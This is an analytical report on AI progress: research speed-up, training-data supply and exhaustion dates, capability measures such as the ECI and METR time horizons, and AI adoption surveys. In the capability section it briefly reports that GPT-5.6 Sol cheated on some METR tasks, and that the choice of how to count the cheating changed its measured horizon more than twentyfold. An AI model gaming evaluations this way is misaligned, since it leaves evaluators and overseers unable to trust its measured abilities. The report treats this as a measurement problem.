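AI companies report that their own models speed up research, but each publishes different statistics. Tadepalli describes Anthropic's attempt to measure this directly. Staff sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain to be automated or how quickly that list is shrinking.

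Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8%. This is a sign that AI made them more productive, but it covers one software project, and code is only one input to research. If researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments, writing the code four times as fast will not produce results four times as fast.

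The evidence supports a moderate speed-up from AI assistance more strongly than a self-sustaining explosion. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models, and nearly all of their uncertainty ranges include 1. Better measurements of r would require data from a period when computing power was not growing severalfold a year, and AI has not had such a period since 2010.

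## Training data: fast growth against a slowly growing supply

The amount of text used to train large language models grew about 2.4-fold a year until 2024, while the supply of public text written by people grows by ten percent a year at most. If both trends had continued, a single training run would have needed all the usable text by about 2028. The largest known datasets have grown more slowly since 2025, and developers have found partial substitutes for human text.

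### The growth of datasets

The table shows some of the largest datasets in a list kept by Epoch AI, which estimates that language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year.

| Model | Date | Text (trillions of words or tokens) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 0.011 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | 15-fold |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 2.1-fold |
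| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 | 3.7-fold |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 2.8-fold |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 2.3-fold |

The average depends on which models and years it covers. *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes*, an older analysis of more than 200 models, found that language datasets grew only about 1.6-fold a year. The list also mixes units. Its figure for Llama 3 is in tokens, but its figure of 9 trillion for DBRX is probably in words, because that model reportedly used 12 trillion tokens. The difference between words and tokens matters little for a quantity that more than doubles every year.

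### How much text there is

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the supply twice. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) put the supply of high-quality text at roughly 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by about 2024. The estimate was based on how much text existed of the kinds developers trained on at the time, which was about half web text and half books, scientific papers, code and news.

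The 2024 version of the paper starts by estimating the size of the web. The researchers chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many pages Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimated that those pages contain about 510 trillion tokens of text.

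Much of this text is too poor to train on, but a model can be trained on the good part several times. After adjusting for both, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective supply at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Repetition accounts for a factor of two to five, so the central estimate may include only 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text.

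Growth in the supply of text is harder to measure. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade with no clear upward trend, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits the index's size. The number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the supply of text grows by 0% to 10% a year.

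The estimated supply rose 30-fold between the two versions, mainly because other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can be better for training than books and papers, and that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss. Yet the expected date moved only from 2024 to 2028.

### When use overtakes supply

Training doesn't destroy text, and any number of developers can use the same pages. Here, using up the supply means that one training run includes all of it, so the next run can't include more. The time until then is

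years = ln(supply / dataset) / ln(dataset growth / supply growth)

where both growth rates are yearly multiples. In April 2024, Llama 3's dataset had 15 trillion tokens and the effective supply was 300 trillion, 20 times as much. Datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year. If the supply grows by 5% a year, the middle of the estimated range, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 2.4/1.05, or 2.29, every year. It reaches 1 after ln 20 / ln 2.29 = 3.6 years, at the end of 2027.

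| Effective supply in 2024 (trillions of tokens) | Years from April 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | Summer 2026 |
| 150 | 2.8 | Early 2027 |
| 300 | 3.6 | End of 2027 |
| 600 | 4.5 | Autumn 2028 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | Spring 2029 |

Halving or doubling the supply moves the date when datasets would match it by only ten months. The tenfold uncertainty in the supply changes the date by less than three years. The supply's growth rate matters even less, since the date is autumn 2027 with no growth and early 2028 with growth of ten percent a year. The growth rate of datasets matters much more. If they grew 1.6-fold a year, they would match the supply in 2031.

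Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Their range is wider than the one in the table because they also allow for uncertainty about how fast datasets will grow. Half of their projection extrapolates past dataset sizes, and the other half derives the size from training compute. By a common rule, the best model for a given amount of compute has about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives

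tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the paper's projected supply for 2028. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, developers would use up the supply a year earlier. In the paper's most extreme case, with 100 times as many, they would have used it up by 2025.

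### What has happened since 2024

No known dataset came close to that in 2025. If the largest dataset had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would have reached about 100 trillion by mid-2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 2026 V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many as V3 in December 2024 but fewer than Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another new model, gives a training total of 12.5 trillion tokens. According to the report, other developers' software would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, so even exact token counts aren't fully comparable.

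The 150 trillion tokens that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, don't fit this pattern. The list gives 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the higher figure may be a poor estimate or include a lot of repeated data. Without it, the largest known dataset grew from 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens in roughly the two years to mid-2026, or about 1.5-fold a year.

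This slowdown doesn't prove that text is running out. Several leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets, and those that do may have had too little computing power to train on more text, or better uses for that power. But 36 trillion tokens is already between a quarter and three-fifths of the unique text that may be usable. Datasets will reach the effective supply around the end of 2032 if they keep growing 1.5-fold a year, or in early 2029 if growth returns to 2.4-fold.

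Some kinds of text are scarcer than these totals suggest. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

### Reading the same text again

Developers already repeat text widely. To find out what a repeated token is worth, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times. For each one, they worked out how much fresh text a model of the same size would need, in a single pass, to predict text equally well. The value of a repeated token is then

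value = (F − U) / (D − U)

where U is the amount of different text, D is the total the model reads, including repeats, and F is the equivalent amount of fresh text. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as fresh text.

A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after about four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. If a developer trains on 100 billion tokens five times and the repeats are worth half as much as fresh text on average, the four extra passes add 400 billion tokens worth 200 billion fresh ones, so the whole run is worth 300 billion. Ten passes at the same average value would be worth 550 billion.

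Repeating data therefore stretches the supply by a factor of about 3 to 5.5, close to the factor of 2 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so repetition can't delay the crossing any further.

More computing power doesn't remove the limit. Chai and Xiong predict that the best result from 500 million unique tokens comes from a model with 164 million parameters that reads them 5.3 times. Beyond that point, both a larger model and more passes make the model's predictions worse. Their main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion.

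Better training methods can get more out of the same text. The main problem with repeating text is overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text instead of patterns that apply elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a strong penalty on large parameter values reduced overfitting by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined such a penalty with repetition, larger models and averaging the predictions of several models. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, this recipe needs about a fifth as much text as the standard one.

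A fivefold saving has the same effect as a fivefold larger supply, and would delay the crossing by about two years at the 2024 growth rates. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, and Llama 3 used 75,000 times as many, but Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist at larger scales.

Developers can also keep the amount of text fixed and build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more training compute before progress levels off. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, developers would exhaust those gains in less than three years.

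### New sources of text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which together with the public web could bring the total to three quadrillion. Using all this private text would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

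AI models can produce text much more cheaply than people can. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on other models' output can become less able to reproduce the rarer and more varied things people write. Mixing in human text reduces this problem, so developers still need some.

Machine-written text also makes new human text harder to find. Pew Research Center ran 10,000 English web pages from July 2026 through a detection program (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). The program found signs of AI writing on 10% of all pages and on more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The program also wrongly flagged about 1%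 of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

If a third of new text is machine-written, a web that grows by 5% a year gains only a little over 3% a year in human text. That brings the crossing forward by less than a month, because nearly all the human text available by then already exists. Separating human text from machine-written text is probably the bigger problem. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated text out of the web data for V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

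### Tasks with checkable answers

Some training needs no human-written answers. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The same method works for computer code that has to pass tests. Developers can produce more of this data by using more computing power, so its supply can grow much faster than the web. AlphaZero learned games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from machine-made examples, both without any human examples.

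For general language models, this training has so far supplemented human text. DeepSeek first trained V4 on its 32 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to develop specialists in different fields before combining them into one model. According to DeepSeek's model card, the first stage uses mainly public internet data and licensed data. Checkable tasks can replace human text for some skills, such as proving theorems, which a model can learn by trial and error. They only reduce the need for human text where knowledge has to come from a record, such as what happened in a particular war.

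They also make the crossing less important for AI as a whole. Models can keep improving after datasets stop growing, through this kind of training and better selection of text. But once a training run includes the whole supply of human text, the amount of human text per run can grow only as fast as the supply, so its growth would drop from 140% a year to between zero and ten percent.

In 2024 the supply of usable text was 20 times the size of the largest openly documented datasets. Growing 2.4-fold a year, datasets use up that margin in less than four years. If datasets grew by 10% a year and the supply by 5%, the margin would last 64 years.

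## Measured capability: why the percentage depends on the scale

The capability of the best AI models is growing by about 8% a year on one leading measure and by several hundred percent a year on another. Both measures show models improving at broadly the same pace, but the percentages differ because one measure is a score with an arbitrary zero and the other is a length of time.

### A score with an arbitrary zero

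Most AI tests become too easy for the best models within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines Epoch AI's results from 41 tests into one score. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, and the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. Dividing 14 by 166 gives growth of 8.4% a year.

The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a test, as a fraction of full marks, is

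expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get half marks. A program estimates all these numbers together from more than a thousand results. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but the models in between connect them, because some took the older tests and some took both.

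The formula depends only on the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the test results can't determine where zero should be. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI set both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, Astra would have 66 points, and the same gain of 14 points a year would be 21% growth. With 1,130 and 1,150, the growth would be 1.2%.

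Temperature has the same problem. Warming from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is a 10% rise, but in Fahrenheit the same warming is from 50 to 51.8 degrees, a 3.6% rise. An ECI of zero doesn't mean no ability, just as zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean no heat. The weakest model in Epoch AI's September data scores 54, and a much weaker one could score below zero.

Epoch AI warns that only the differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful, not the absolute values. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. By that standard, growth of ten percent a year would mean that progress accelerates, because it would require a gain of 16.6 points in the first year, which is more than the current trend, and 39 points in the tenth.

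On any given test, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by the same factor. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5, which is 20 ECI points higher, scored 87%. The odds rose 89-fold over those 20 points, or about 23-fold for the 14 points gained in a year. The factor is smaller on tests with a wider range of difficulty, so it can't serve as a general growth rate either.

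### A measure in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Percentage growth in this measure has a clear meaning because task length has a true zero, so 12 hours is six times as long as 2 hours in any unit.

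METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

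| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

The figures for GPT-2, o3 and Opus 4.6 come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR estimates that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 228% a year. Growth has been faster recently, with a sixfold increase from o3 to Opus 4.6 in less than ten months, or a doubling every 3.8 months. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, gives a doubling time of four months, which is growth of 700% a year.

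The ECI implies a similar growth rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 600%. The same progress is therefore 8.4% a year when measured in ECI points and about 600% when measured in hours. The percentages differ because the ECI behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth in the time horizon adds a fixed number of ECI points each year.

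METR can no longer measure the best models well. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how METR treats the tasks on which the model cheated. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if they count as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Compared with the horizon for Opus 4.6 four months earlier, they would mean a slight decline, a sixfold increase or a 22-fold increase.

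Even the earlier values are less exact than they look. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. Errors of that size greatly affect the growth rate calculated over six months, but have little effect on the rate since 2019, when the horizon was a few seconds.

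The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. In a separate comparison, software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding test. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ greatly between fields.

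### Scores out of 100

A model that gets 90% on a test can raise its score by ten percent only once, to 99%, but its error rate can keep halving, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%.

Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier early in the year, and Fable 5 reached 88% in June. In September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The score grew about ninefold in the first half of the year, then by 11% in three months, and can grow by only about 2% more before reaching 100%.

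In the later months, errors fell by a much larger proportion than scores rose. Vellum, an AI software company, gives unrounded scores of 87.8% and 97.6% for this tier, so errors fell from 12.2% to 2.4%, a fivefold drop. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad and its successor Mythos 5 scored 99.8%, a 3% gain in the score but a 16-fold drop in errors.

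Error rates become uninformative once few errors remain. The two FrontierMath scores are consistent with five wrong answers and then one on a 41-problem test, and a difference of four problems is a weak basis for any growth rate. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. People usually stop using a test before scores reach that limit. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September, with top scores around 94%, because the best models had saturated it.

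### How long the trends have held

The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. The ECI trend covers a shorter period and has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024, and since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024.

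The current trend looks like a slowdown when measured in percentages, although the pace in points stayed the same. Fourteen points were 10.2% of the best reasoning model's score in September 2024 and 8.4% of Astra's score two years later.

The trend has closely matched one score that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted its line to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The line gives 165.8 for mid-September, and Astra scored 166. As of 1 September, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten the June record, so an observer could easily have concluded that progress was stalling.

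Globaia reports a newer top score of 174, close to the upper end of the range Epoch AI's trend gives for late November. But it lists GPT-4 at 122, about four points lower than in the September data, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Scores shift whenever Epoch AI adds tests and recalculates the index. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 in one version and 162.5 in another, a difference of more than a month's progress.

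The speed-up may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly accelerated on three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a mathematics index), where separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models on unusual programming problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

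The three measures that sped up rely mostly on code and mathematics, where developers can train models on tasks with checkable answers. Progress may be slower in work that is harder to grade.

### Overlapping S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the 15 record-setting models. Its steepest point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

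An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The best models released shortly before and after that date had horizons of just over two hours, so the ceiling should be between four and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same week as the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twice the supposed ceiling, so this version of the argument has failed.

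The S-curve seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 instead of 340. But that comparison measured errors in the horizon itself, so the result depended mostly on the last few models, and an error on GPT-2's two-second horizon had almost no effect. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. The S-curve also has an extra number to adjust. METR objects that before growth slows, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

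The more interesting version has two S-curves, one for a model's basic skills and one for reasoning. In simplified form,

time horizon = basic skills × (1 + reasoning)

Because basic skills and reasoning multiply in the fitted model, rapid growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. Similarly, American electricity use kept growing as homes added new appliances, even after most already had the older ones. In the model, basic skills passed their steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its steepest point in June 2026. From then on, reasoning could at most double. If basic skills had almost levelled off by then, the time horizon could grow to little more than double its level at that point, unless a new breakthrough started another curve.

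This version is harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026. The matter isn't settled by METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fit either a plateau or very rapid growth. The ECI shows no slowdown so far. Astra was on the trend line in September, and Epoch AI still put the pace at 14 points a year in November. At the old rate of 5 points per doubling, a limit of one more doubling after June would be a score of 167.5, 5 points above Fable 5's 162.5. Globaia's figure of 174 would exceed that limit if it is on the same scale.

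Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and don't present their curves as a firm forecast. Although the single curve failed, their underlying point still holds. A smooth exponential may depend on a series of separate breakthroughs, and the data can't show when the next one will come.

### If computing power grows more slowly

The other argument for a slowdown depends on what developers put in. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to the computing power used for research and training:

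growth of time horizon = c × growth of computing power

Both growth rates are logarithmic, and c is a constant. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and improvements get harder to find. Efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too, so growth in the horizon ultimately depends on growth in compute.

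At OpenAI, the horizon and computing power grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If the logarithmic growth rate of computing power halved, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven, and its yearly growth would fall from 228% to 81%. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

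The experimental support is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods were the same at every size. Ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that continues, extra compute will lengthen the horizon less than the forecast assumes.

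The model also assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research, which rules out the runaway acceleration that some researchers expect once AI does the research itself. If human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Results since publication have been better than even the forecast that assumes no slowdown. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, the best model in February 2026 would have managed tasks of about four hours, a third of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The slowdown the paper describes hasn't started, so its main prediction is still untested. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year. With each dollar buying 49% more each year, computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year, though some of it goes to serving customers.

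The rule also seems not to have predicted the speed-up. With c close to 1, the horizon should grow 4.5-fold a year if computing power does, but judging by the ECI, it seems to have grown about 7-fold. Whitfill and colleagues derived the rule from constant growth in both quantities, but the horizon's growth stopped being constant once reasoning models appeared. Evidently, a new method can help developers get more progress from the same growth in computing power. A large slowdown in the growth of computing power would probably still slow the horizon's growth, but the exact proportion is doubtful.

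Taken literally, the rule implies that the time horizon would grow by only ten percent a year if the computing power used for research and training also grew by about ten percent a year.

### What a ten percent forecast would have to specify

A forecast of ten percent growth in capability needs a quantity with a true zero. The ECI doesn't have one, so forecasts that use it should be in points a year. For a test, the error rate is a better quantity to forecast than the score. Cutting errors by ten percent a year would raise a model's score from 90% to about 96.5% in a decade.

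For the time horizon, the forecaster must also name the kind of task and the required success rate, because a model's horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%. The task set must include enough long tasks, and the forecaster must decide in advance how to count cheating, a choice that changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than 20-fold. The forecast also needs a limit on cost, because developers can often improve results by letting a model compute for longer. It needs a starting value and a date as well.

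If the best public model's 50% horizon on self-contained software tasks grew by ten percent a year from 12 hours in February 2026, it would be 13.2 hours a year later and 31 hours in 2036. A working month is about 170 hours, so at that rate models would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2053. They would get there in the spring of 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if it doubled every four.

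## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

The share of people or firms using AI is growing by about 20% to 50% a year, depending on whom researchers count. No share can grow that fast for long. Growth among American adults will probably drop below 10% a year within two years. The amount of work each user gives to AI has far more room to grow, but it is harder to measure.

### Three measures of adoption

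Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* gives the quarterly share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who say they use it, whether for their job or outside it, based on a nationally representative online survey. The share rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, 45.2% of employed adults used it for their job, according to the economists' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

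The US Census Bureau instead surveys businesses, asking a large sample every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. At first the question covered only use "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. It reached 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

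Microsoft publishes the best available worldwide series. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The estimate is based on anonymized data about activity on computers and phones, not a survey, and is adjusted for each country's population, devices and internet access. It rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, and then to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The second-quarter increase was one percentage point, or 5.6%, not the 1% growth given in that headline.

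The last column of the table shows how long each share could grow by exactly ten percent a year before it reached 100%.

| Who | Period | Share using AI | Growth per year | Points per year | Years left at ten percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 51.9% to 61.8% | 19% | 9.9 | 5 |
| US workers, for their job | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 35.1% to 45.2% | 29% | 10.1 | 8 |
| US firms, old question | September 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | about 60% | about 3 | – |
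| US firms, new question | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 49% | 8.3 | 15 |
| World, working age | First half of 2025 to Q2 2026 | 15.1% to 18.8% | 22% | 3.3 | 17.5 |

The share of American adults who use AI has risen by 9.6 to 9.9 percentage points between any quarter and the same quarter a year later. Growth in percentage terms has slowed from 22% to 19% a year because the base is larger.

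### Two changes of question

Joining the Census figures into one series overstates growth, because the change in the question's wording alone nearly doubled the figure. The joined series rises from 3.7% in September 2023 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, or about 84% a year, which is faster than growth under either wording.

The Bureau had good reason to change the question. The payments company Ramp had complained for nearly a year that the old one missed most AI use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some businesses used AI for hiring or accounting but answered no because they didn't regard that as producing anything. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing.

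Adoption rates before and after the survey question changed can still be compared roughly. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits two straight lines to the old series and finds a rise of 1.2 points a year until August 2024 and 4.4 points a year after that. Poleg chose the break date to fit the data, so the exact timing means little. About 1.8 times as many firms report using AI under the new question as under the old one, so 4.4 points on the old scale correspond to about 8 on the new, close to the actual rise of 8.3 points a year since November 2025. On this rough conversion, firms have kept adopting AI at about the pace they had reached before the question changed.

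Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, after 24.6% under the previous wording. The series had already moved by more than a point between earlier surveys, so these results give no sign that the new term confused many businesses.

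Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption of AI. In a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed (2026), businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. However, these surveys asked firms to forecast only six months ahead, not a decade.

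### What ceiling to assume

An S-curve gives a more realistic forecast than a constant ten percent a year. With N as the share of users and K as the ceiling, the quantity

ln(N / (K − N))

rises by the same amount, k, every year. With a ceiling of 100%, it was −0.22 for American adults in the third quarter of 2024 and 0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. That is a rise of 0.70 in 1.75 years, so k is about 0.40. By the logistic formula, growth then falls to ten percent a year when 76% of adults use AI, 1.7 years after the latest survey.

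Other ceilings give other dates:

| Who | Assumed ceiling | Growth falls below ten percent a year after | Share using AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 100% | 1.7 years | 76% |
| US adults | 90% | 1.2 years | 71% |
| US adults | 80% | 0.7 years | 67% |
| World, working age | 100% | 7.9 years | 59% |
| World, working age | 70% | 6.0 years | 44% |
| World, working age | 53% | 4.5 years | 35% |

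The lower ceilings for the world are roughly the share of people with internet access and the share with basic digital skills, both weighted averages of Microsoft's figures for richer and poorer countries. These ceilings rise as more people get online and learn those skills, so the dates based on them are probably too early.

We can rule out a ceiling of 70% for American adults with some confidence. On a curve with that ceiling, the yearly gain would have shrunk from about 13 points to 6 over the survey period, but the actual gain stayed near 10. Data from other countries also suggest a higher ceiling. By Microsoft's count, which gives lower figures than the American survey, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates already used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Choosing between ceilings of 80% and 100% is much harder, because the curves pass through the first and last of only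 eight readings, and the last was unusually high, with a gain of 3.9 points in one quarter.

A forecast of *average* growth holds for longer, because fast early years make up for slow later ones. With a ceiling of 100%, growth in the American share would average at least ten percent a year for about three and a half years, and growth in the world share would do so for more than 16 years.

### Why the surveys disagree

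Allen compares three estimates of AI adoption in the United States from the last two months of 2025. The Census figure for firms is 18%. Bick and colleagues' figure for workers who use generative AI on the job is 41%. The figure from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives that weights each firm by its number of employees, is 78%.

Adoption rates can differ greatly depending on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by employment. Suppose 99 firms have five employees each and one has 500. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% by firm count and about 50% by employment. In the US, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Large firms also use AI more. In Willison's chart of the Census data, average adoption is 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 28% among those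 with fewer than 100.

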